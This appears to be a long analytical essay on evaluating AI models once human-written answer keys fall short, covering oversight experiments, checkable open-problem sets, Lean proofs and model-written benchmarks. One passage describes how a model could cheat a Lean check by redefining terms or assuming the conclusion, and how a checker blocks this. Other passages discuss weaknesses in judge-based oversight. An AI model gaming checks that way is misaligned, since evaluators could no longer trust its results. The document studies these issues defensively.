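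Errors in those answer keys distort the evidence about oversight. Auditors could not settle 28% of Humanity's Last Exam. If a judge in Jiang and colleagues' study sided with a correct adviser but the key was wrong, the verdict was counted as a failure of the method. This could explain part of debate's poor results on that exam, but probably not all of them, because debate did no better than chance on some of the other question sets. Kenton and colleagues also had trouble with ambiguous questions. In six of the 12 debates they read from a test of common misconceptions, the judge erred because the dishonest debater had exploited an ambiguity.

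Mistakes in the answer key distort the results more when the weak supervisor makes the same mistakes than when they are random. In the example where the three scores are 60%, 75% and 90%, if each question has two possible answers and the key is wrong on a random 10% of them, the measured scores become 58%, 70% and 82%, and the gap recovered is still 50%. If the weak supervisor instead makes the same mistakes as the key, while the stronger models get those questions right, the supervisor's score rises to 70% and the other two fall to 65% and 80%. The gap recovered is then (65 − 70) / (80 − 70), or −50%, so a method that works appears to do harm. This is an extreme case, but people who write keys and people who label training data often have the same education and use the same sources, so some overlap in their mistakes is likely.

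The shortage of trusted answer keys therefore weakens the evidence for the methods meant to relieve it. Researchers can reasonably reply that they don't need the hardest questions, because they can weaken the judge instead. Khan and colleagues hid from the judge a story that any careful reader could have understood, and Burns and colleagues used a model at about the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 on tasks with known answers. Keys for such experiments are easy to obtain, and weaker judges will be available however strong the best models become. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators in their benchmarking method with weaker models, the ranking of the tested models stayed consistent.

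Experiments in which a weak model supervises a strong one may not show how well people could supervise a model that has surpassed them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that small models may make different kinds of mistakes from people, and that human mistakes may be easier for a future model to imitate. Their large models were also trained on a lot of text by people who were good at the tasks. That text may have made the right answers easy to elicit, but no such text exists for abilities that no person has.

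Human judges did much better than model judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, which suggests that experiments with model judges may underestimate how well debate works with human ones. But Kenton and colleagues say it is uncertain whether people could follow a superhuman AI's arguments at all, and experiments between two models that are both weaker than an expert can't settle that. Burns and colleagues could measure how much of the gap GPT-4 recovered because they had the correct labels for every task. Researchers won't have those labels for questions that only the strongest model can answer, so they won't be able to measure the gap.

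## Unsolved problems and tasks a program can check, 2025 to 2026

Test makers don't need an answer key for an unsolved problem if a program can check proposed solutions. One example is finding a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. For decades nobody could find one with 668 rows, although mathematicians had settled every smaller case. A program can check a proposed grid of that size by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a few seconds on a laptop. The programmer has to know what a Hadamard matrix is but doesn't have to know how to find one.

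When a program can check solutions to a task, nobody has to be better than the model at it, and there is no recorded answer that could be wrong. But someone still has to find a task worth doing and write a check that accepts right solutions and rejects wrong ones.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

In January 2026 Epoch AI released a pilot set of 14 unsolved mathematics problems, which had grown to 50 by the end of July. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) judges how much a solution would matter. A problem in the lowest of the four tiers must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. For a problem in the highest tier, the typical mathematician in any field would want to hear about the solution. A program must also be able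 to check whatever a model submits.

One pilot problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as M23. M23 belongs to a small family of exceptional patterns and was the last of them without a known polynomial. Software can quickly work out the symmetries of a given polynomial, but Epoch AI said no known technique, including large computer searches, could find one with this pattern.

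Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. No program can check every case, so the model submits an algorithm for producing the constructions. The checking program, or verifier, runs it on numbers for which nobody has a construction and searching for one would take too long. An algorithm that passes probably works for every number, but the test doesn't prove it.

The mathematician who proposes a problem also writes its verifier, and Epoch AI tests the verifier on easier versions of the problem with known solutions. Paying mathematicians for this work is the project's main cost. More money would not necessarily produce many more problems, though, because it is hard to think of one that is unsolved, interesting and checkable. Most open problems are not checkable because they require a proof of a general statement rather than an object such as a grid or a polynomial.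 On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham said he didn't think AI systems were much good at finding suitable problems either.

Suitable problems are hard to choose. Epoch AI's change log records five withdrawals between March and September. Two problems were withdrawn because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. One of these, about identifying knots that can be undone by passing the string through itself once, had been in the pilot's highest tier. Epoch AI withdrew a third problem because it was no longer confident that a solution small enough for the verifier existed.

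Epoch AI withdrew the other two problems because they turned out not to be important enough, after AI had already solved both. One was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it and failed. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* had announced the AI solution to this problem as a milestone. AI may have solved the less important problems first, or a problem may look less important once it is solved.

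By mid-September, Epoch AI had marked the 668-row Hadamard matrix as solved by AI, though it would revise this if the team of three people and Claude reported a larger human contribution. Mathematicians working with AI also solved the M23 problem. One of them thought it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI at first credited the solution to people, and a month later it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

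A set like this can't produce a percentage score for each model. Epoch AI retires a problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so a model may fail because no such solution exists.

### Erdős problems checked in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A model writes its argument in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. This lets researchers test models on general statements as well as on objects.

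Epoch AI used Lean for FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. A model can prove or disprove each conjecture, so a false one is still a valid task.

Bloom, who chose the problems for the test, runs a website that lists 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. He had previously criticised the use of that list to measure AI progress. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the listed problems vary hugely in difficulty, and many of the ones AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. For the test, Bloom picked problems whose solutions would earn a person a paper in a high-level journal. He admits that the choice is personal. Seven of the problems he picked are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum),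 a topic he particularly likes.

Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If someone mistranslated the conjecture, a valid proof may settle the wrong question. A Google DeepMind library supplied 50 of the statements. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's staff acknowledged that they were not Lean experts, that errors might remain and that they were looking for more reviewers.

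A model could also cheat, for instance by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true or by adding the conclusion as an assumption. The test therefore uses Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator rebuilds each proof in a separate environment and accepts it only if the statement and all the definitions it depends on are unchanged.

Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

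One of the two was problem 126, which concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of n different whole numbers. For the set 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős asked whether the number of primes must grow faster than the logarithm of n. Astra took 16 hours and $247 to prove that it must. When Epoch AI ran the problem again, Astra found other proofs, the strongest of which shows that the number of primes grows at least in proportion to √n.

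Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and the total rose to five problems.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
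| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős's Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

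The solutions look cheap in the table because it leaves out failed attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI had also paid for 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems, and none succeeded. The original run cost about $10,000 per solved problem.

### What a score near zero can tell

The four models that scored zero may differ a good deal in ability. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, it will score zero on 68 problems about half the time. With a 3% chance, it will still score zero about one time in eight. Astra is probably better than the other four models, because it solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt. But the test can't rank those four, and one of them could improve several-fold and still score zero.

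Small details of the rules also matter when scores are this low. Astra disproved problem 1 during the official run, but Epoch AI had metered its spending at an older model's prices. At Astra's real prices, the solution cost $405, over the $300 limit. Counting it would have raised the score from 3% to 4%.

Both problems can fade as models improve, and a test on which scores start near zero leaves plenty of room for improvement. For now, though, training a model on open problems this hard is difficult, because it learns little from tasks it almost never completes and each success costs about $10,000.

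### How quickly open problems run out

All 68 problems were open in August, but people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release in October. The solutions don't affect the results of models that Epoch AI had tested by then, because those models' training data ended before any solution was published. For later models, Epoch AI can compare scores on only the problems that remain unsolved, which will number at most 51.

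djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems and people relying heavily on them have also solved dozens of open problems across mathematics within a few months. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with Claude resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem.

Mathematicians can always ask new questions, and Bloom left hundreds of unsolved Erdős problems out of his selection. But an old problem is useful as a test in good part because capable people have tried it and failed. A question asked today has no such record, and under the ten-year rule for Open Problems it would not qualify until 2036. Test makers could relax the rule, but then they would have to guess how hard a new problem is, which is difficult for a mathematician who can't solve it.

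### The work of writing a proof in Lean

Lean also tests whether a model can write its argument in a form that Lean accepts. A model may find a correct argument, but its budget may run out before it has done this. When an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about points in the plane, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version came to 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's mathematical library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. The Lean version had to prove that theorem from first principles.

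Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability. This is partly why Epoch AI wrote separate verifiers for Open Problems. Separate verifiers avoid the extra work but exclude most of mathematics, so neither approach is clearly better.

Models have become fairly good at translating written proofs into Lean. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models theorems from 24 advanced sources, mostly university courses, along with the written proofs. The models had to produce Lean proofs for at most $200 each. GPT-6 Astra completed 281 of the 341 tasks, and no model completed 59 of them. About 94% of the proof code in Astra's solutions was for supporting results and definitions rather than the target theorems. Published course material is probably easier to formalize than new research, but the results suggest that cost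 is becoming less of an obstacle.

The models depended heavily on being able to test their work. On tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 71% of the time when it could run Lean, read the error messages and try again, but less than 3% of the time when it had to answer in one go without tools. A human expert could give similar feedback on a draft proof, but not hundreds of times in a row.

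People still had to write the theorem statements. The researchers, most of them at Meta, hired experts with at least a PhD through Labelbox, a data vendor, to write each statement and the definitions it needed in Lean. A second expert reviewed each one, and then the researchers reviewed it with help from AI models. The experts had to know both advanced mathematics and Lean, which is rarer than knowing either one. But they were stating known theorems, which an expert can do even if a model can prove everything the expert can.

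OpenAI's October release needed the same kind of checking on a larger scale. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced full or partial results on 372. About 156 of those results (42%) came with complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. A specialist has to make that comparison, although it takes far less time than reading a research proof. For the other results, specialists had to read the proofs themselves.

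### Programs as answer keys

In programming, a test maker can use existing software as the answer key. In MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, a model has to recreate existing programs. For each one, it gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run. If the documentation is vague, the model can try an input on the original and see the output.

One task is to recreate the reference program for CommonMark, a precise standard for turning simply formatted text into web pages. The program has about 16,000 lines of code, and Adamczewski guessed, very tentatively, that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to rewrite it. Models could already do it when he described the project on the Epoch AI podcast. They could not yet recreate Pkl, an Apple programming language of roughly 100,000 lines, even after reading and writing as many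 as a billion tokens (word fragments). His best guess was that they would succeed with a larger budget. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), published that June, describes AI as able to recreate entire programs.

The test's developers can make it harder by choosing a bigger program. Adamczewski mentioned the core of the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. No single person could rewrite that, but nobody has to, because the original program already shows the right output. An ordinary engineer can therefore set a task far beyond their own ability, something the mathematicians in Leipzig and Berkeley found very difficult.

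MirrorCode has limits too. The source code of many well-known programs is public, so a model may remember parts of it. The benchmark also covers only work that someone has specified down to the last character of output, so a model could do very well on it and still be poor at deciding what a program ought to do. Better coding tests alone may not make models easy to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

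Another option is a task without a perfect answer. AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. If a standard program takes ten seconds to solve a set of equations and a model's version gives the same results in two, the model has made it five times as fast, and a later model could make it six times as fast. ALE-Bench has models write programs that search for good solutions to problems with many constraints. PostTrainBench has a model post-train another model, which means training it further, after it has learned from raw text, to make it more useful.

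Each of these can have a human baseline, but the test remains informative after a model passes it. In May 2026, Burnham wrote for Epoch AI that there was no reason to stop at 51.1% on PostTrainBench, apparently the human baseline. He expected such tests to stay relevant even if AI did all the work, because there will always be resources to use more efficiently. He seems right that they will stay useful, but an optimisation task can still stop distinguishing between models once several have found nearly the fastest possible program, because the remaining differences between them will be tiny.

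### Work without a checker, and the people still needed

Most professional work can't be checked with a tool like Lean or a stopwatch, so developers pay for rubrics. Even in mathematics, a program can check only part of what specialists care about. First Proof (2026) ran a third batch of ten research problems in October, with human referees grading written proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36, and a system built around it solved nine for $1,888. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the answers of five systems. If all of them stayed for both days, the grading took more than a day of expert time per answer.

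For that effort, the referees also judged how clearly the AI systems wrote and whether they credited earlier work. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. A check in Lean would not have covered the writing or the citations.

Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI raises the possibility that models are unusually well suited to problems a program can check. Developers can also train a model directly against the checking program, so models may improve fastest on these tasks.

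Some of the people these tests still need are scarcer than others. Software engineers who can add programs to MirrorCode are easy to find, although Adamczewski did most of the engineering himself and thought three engineers would have made the work much faster. Far fewer people can confirm that a Lean statement matches a research problem, but each check is short, and existing libraries supplied most of the Erdős statements. The scarcest are probably mathematicians who can think of an important problem with a checkable answer. However, one person with the right knowledge can select a whole set of problems, as Bloom did for the Erdős set, helped by a catalogue he had been building since 2023.

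Mathematicians who want to use the ideas in the solutions also have to understand them, though a developer who only wants a score does not. Bloom wrote informal explanations of Astra's five solutions, which he and Adamczewski describe as placeholders until experts write proper papers. After a first look, they thought Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult and expects people to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

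## Models write the questions and people settle disputes, 2026

Developers don't need an answer key when a program can check solutions, but most expert work has no such program. For some of that work, a developer could have models write the questions, answer them and look for each other's mistakes. People would decide only whether an alleged mistake is real. In February 2026, Marro and colleagues proposed a test of this kind, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. It greatly reduced how much people had to grade, but it did not produce questions that the best models often failed, which are the kind developers are short of.

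### The post-comprehension regime

Marro and colleagues use the term "post-comprehension regime" for a situation in which the usual tests, with human-written questions and an answer key, no longer detect significant improvement in the best models. They expect at least one of four conditions to hold then, and argue that each is likely.

1. People can't reliably write questions at the models' level. Such a question has to be too hard for the models, have a definite answer and take its author a reasonable amount of effort. Few people can manage this near the limits of human knowledge, and making a problem longer or more complicated often makes it ambiguous before it makes it harder.
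2. People can't confirm an answer key, even when a model proposes one. Algebra software and AI assistants help, but someone has to use them correctly, interpret their output and trust it. With a long enough solution, that becomes too much work.
3. People can't judge a complete answer, for the same reasons.
4. Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because nobody can tell a deep problem from a badly posed one without nearly solving it.

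The Leipzig workshop suggests that the first condition is already close to being met for short-answer mathematics, though not for office work or visual puzzles. The argument for the second and third is weaker where a model can write its proof in Lean, because people then only have to check the statement, however long the proof is. This counters Marro and colleagues' objection that people who can't read a long AI-written formal proof are forced to trust the AI. Their other objection, that many important tasks can't be written in a formal language at all, is much stronger.

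### Witnesses of error

The method depends on mistakes being easier to confirm than to find, as they often were in the audits of answer keys. A witness of error is evidence that an answer is wrong, and someone can check it by reading only a small part of the answer. It might be a counterexample to a lemma, an input on which a program fails, a slip in a line of algebra, or two statements that contradict each other. The First Proof referees produced one when they constructed a counterexample to a false lemma in one of the AI proofs.

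An answer is critique-resilient if no critic raises an objection to it that a verifier upholds. The verifier is a person or model with limited time. This standard replaces an answer key and is explicitly relative to the critics, the verifier and the time allowed, so a stronger critic could later overturn an answer that has survived.

Critics can object that an answer contains an error, or that it skips so much that nobody could check it in the time available. They can also object that the question is contradictory, incomplete or ambiguous. The scheme assumes that a verifier never upholds a false objection, which neither people nor models can guarantee.

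### One question through the protocol

Suppose a model writes the question "If a whole number n greater than 1 divides 2ⁿ − 2 exactly, must n be prime?" This invented question is far too easy for current models, but it is short enough to follow.

1. Model A writes the question and has to answer it. It answers no, because 341 divides 2³⁴¹ − 2 but isn't prime (it is 11 × 31).
2. The other models look for faults in the question and in A's answer. If A had given 15 as its example, a critic could have pointed out that 2¹⁵ − 2 is 32,766, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 15. A single upheld objection removes the question. Here A's answer survives.
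3. Model B, a rival, answers yes. Its proof uses the theorem that every prime n divides 2ⁿ − 2, and wrongly assumes that the reverse is also true.
4. A must either accept B's answer or say what is wrong with it. It offers 341 as a witness. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, or 3 × 341 + 1, it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. So does 2³⁴⁰, which is 34 copies of 2¹⁰ multiplied together, and 2³⁴¹ therefore leaves a remainder of 2.
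5. A and B can argue about the objection for up to five turns each, as in the debate experiments, and either can concede.
6. The models that are not involved vote on the objection. A unanimous verdict stands.
7. If the judges disagree, a person reads the objection, the witness and the argument, and decides. A person who can't decide leaves the case unresolved, and it doesn't count.

The person in step 7 needs to understand remainders but doesn't have to solve the question or read the rest of B's proof. A wins if its objection stands, and B wins if A accepts the answer or the objection fails. B also loses if it gives no answer.

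### How the scores work

Nobody labels the questions as easy or hard. A statistical model works out their difficulty from who won:

Pr(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ)

- β is the answerer's strength. It is high for a model whose answers usually stand.
- α is the strength of the model that wrote the question. It is high for a model whose valid questions often defeat the others.
- δ is how much harder this question is than that author's questions usually are.
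- σ is the function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If β is 2, α is 1 and δ is 0, the answerer has a 73% chance of winning. If the same author writes a question with a δ of 1, the chance falls to 50%.

The author's score, α, combines the ability to write hard questions with the ability to find mistakes. The calculation can't separate the two, because when B's answer stands, the question may have been easy or A may have missed an error.

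### The experiment

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in total. The other seven models had to answer each question, which made 2,464 question-and-answer pairs. Models had up to five tries at writing a valid question, but 81 questions were still removed because of objections, leaving 1,897 pairs.

The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. The judges unanimously upheld 566 objections, rejected 10 and left 44 for people to decide (the published counts add up to 620, not 618). People settled another 17 disputes about the questions and the question writers' own answers.

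The people who settled disputes all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and could use any tool, including language models. Counting earlier trials, they settled 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly one every half hour. At that rate, grading all 1,819 answers in the main experiment would have taken about 900 hours. The best argument for the method is that it saves so much expert time.

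The answerers' scores ranked the models in much the same order as three mathematics contests did. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.85 with AIME 2025, 0.83 with BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 with HMMT February 2025. Scores calculated from some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result.

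### Easy questions and old models

The correlations are less impressive given which models took part. In this table, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the answers were right.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Answers judged correct | Valid questions, out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 96% | 99% | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 97% | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 97% | 44 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 89% | 97% | 44 |
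| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 45% | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 39% | 37 |
| Phi-4 | 20% | 32% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 16% | 8 |

Four of the models were among the best of late 2025, and the other four, including GPT-3.5 from 2022, were much weaker. A ranking that put the right four models on top but ordered each group of four at random would have an average correlation of 0.76 with any of the contests. The reported values of 0.82 to 0.85 are only a little higher. They show that the method can distinguish GPT-5.2 from GPT-3.5, which any ordinary mathematics test could also do.

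The questions were also easy for the strongest models, which got at least 97% of them right. One of Claude's questions asks for the singular points and the genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴, an exercise a graduate student might get in a first course on algebraic geometry. The high scores aren't surprising, because the models that wrote the questions had to answer them correctly. A model can write a question that it can solve and equally strong models can't, but these models rarely did.

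Marro and colleagues also tested whether people could still settle disputes between models that had surpassed them, by replacing the people with weak models such as GPT-3.5. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. But people had decided only about 2% of the results, so even poor substitutes could not have changed the rankings much.

The weak models also agreed closely with the people's individual verdicts. That is better evidence, but nearly all the objections in the experiment were justified, so a judge who upheld every objection without reading it would have agreed with 566 of the 576 unanimous verdicts.

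Even an easy dispute can be sent to a person. In one published case, an answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, and the model that wrote it admitted the mistake. Five judges upheld the objection. GPT-3.5, a weak judge, voted against it while explaining that the admission showed the objection was valid. The case went to a person because of this contradiction.

As in the oversight experiments, weak models are an imperfect stand-in for people facing a superhuman model. GPT-3.5 had probably seen much of this standard mathematics in training.

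### Errors that nobody challenges

An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. Every other model critiques the answer given by the model that wrote the question, but only the question's author critiques the other models' answers. If the author accepts one of those, no judge or person reviews it, which happened with 1,201 of the 1,819 answers.

Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. Using GPT-5.4, they found that the answers contradicted each other in 160 of 3,779 pairs (about 4%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% when one of the answers came from GPT-3.5, and below 0.5% between the four strongest models. The low rate is reassuring only if strong models make different mistakes, because this comparison can't detect errors they share.

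Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 for the models' written verdicts. At that correlation, both accept about 2.1%, or about four times as many.

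They tested 15 openly available models of very different sizes. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Many of these models are far weaker than today's best judges, so the figure is probably too high for a panel of leading models. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more accurate. If that continues, agreement between judges will become weaker evidence of correctness just as people become less able to check it.

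Choosing judges from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. They also cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading judges carries about as much information as two independent votes.

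In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, people see a dispute only when the judges disagree, so they never see a mistake that all the judges share. A developer could have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, which would take little time because each concerns a single objection. Checking a sample of accepted answers would take much longer. Nobody has pointed to a possible error in those answers, so a person would have to work through each one in full, which the method was meant to avoid.

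Researchers can find some shared errors without an expert. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum error rate. For models that are consistently wrong, that minimum can be far below the true rate.

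### Fields without local evidence of error

Marro and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and say that it suits fields where wrong answers usually have witnesses. They exclude subjective judgments and some mathematics, such as claims that an object exists when nobody has constructed one.

Non-experts can sometimes check a factual answer against a source. In the dispute about the ampoule in Humanity's Last Exam, a reader could check the relevant chapter of the pharmacy standard without being a pharmacist. But an answer can be wrong even when no part of it contains an identifiable error. A historian's summary may get every fact right but give a minor cause too much weight. A business plan may be sensible and still be worse than one that nobody thought of. In such cases, a person has to judge the whole answer, as Remote Labor Index graders do.

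The rule about obscure answers partly addresses this problem, because a critic can object that an important step is missing. But the rule can also make a correct answer lose for being too brief, since a strong model might skip a step that is obvious to it but that a weaker judge can't fill in.

### Other systems in which models write the questions

No published system has yet kept producing valid and increasingly hard questions for the best models, although some have done so for weaker ones.

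The closest comparison is *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), in which ten models questioned each other over 3,600 rounds. The questioner uses its opponent's results so far to write a new question that targets the opponent's weaknesses, with an answer and a way to check it. Three other models, acting as judges, have to approve the question before the opponent sees it. The questioner gains a point if the opponent fails and loses a point if the judges reject the question. Repeated successes in one subject earn less.

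GPT-5.5 was the best questioner, exposing a failure in 23.1% of its rounds, though its opponents included models running with little or no reasoning. It answered 98.6% of the approved questions correctly. The other nine models had 360 attempts to write a question it would fail, and the published rates imply that they succeeded about four times. The panel of three model judges could easily have made four mistakes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not yet audited its decisions. The other models were therefore no better a source of hard questions for the tournament's strongest model than the annotators were for the 99% accurate model in the first section's example.

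The questions seem to expose real weaknesses in other models. When a questioner returned to a subject in which its opponent had failed in earlier games, the opponent failed 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% in subjects without an earlier failure. Results varied by subject. Judges rejected 39.6% of the logic questions, while questions in the humanities and social sciences exposed a failure in only 1.4% of rounds.

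Models that answer well don't always write good questions. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 91.3% of the questions it was asked in LivingArena, but the judges rejected 30% of the ones it wrote. Sometimes a model found a flaw while checking its question, then corrected its reasoning but not the question. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), where models designed 16,669 questions, skill at answering and skill at design correlated at only 0.37.

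Zheng and colleagues also suggest that many model-written tests look hard because their questions are faulty. Models that wrote more faulty questions tended to produce tests that separated strong and weak models less well, with a correlation of −0.62. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation comes from six models and weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5-mini, which did best on both measures.

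*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) avoided faulty answer keys by having models write short programs and ask each other what the programs would output. Running the program gives the right answer. Over 50 rounds, two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, wrote questions that the others found progressively harder. Questions written by four weaker models also ranked the two Sonnet models correctly, so the writers did not have to be as strong as the models they were testing. But Gould and colleagues point out that a model that can run code solves these questions trivially, and leading models now routinely run code.

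Training a model on questions it writes itself takes many more questions, and their quality can collapse. Li, Huang and colleagues studied R-Zero in *Questioning the Questions* (2026). In this method, one copy of a small model writes mathematics questions and another learns to solve them. In samples of 200 questions per round, the valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero then keeps the questions on which the solver's repeated attempts partly disagree, because those should be the right difficulty. But attempts also disagree when a question makes no sense, so the filter lowered the valid share to about 28%. The questions also became repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round.

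Li and colleagues got better results by teaching the solver to reject invalid questions and having another copy of the model look for repeated ones. After ten rounds of training, their model scored 5.75 points higher on mathematics tests than at the start, while R-Zero's scored 11.57 points lower. *D²Evo* (2026) reports that basing new questions on existing ones made them harder over three rounds, while the share with correct answers rose.

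Both projects relied on a stronger model than the one being trained. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the examples from which their solver learned to recognise invalid questions, and *D²Evo* used GPT-5.2's answers as the standard of correctness. A developer training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to supply these labels or answers.
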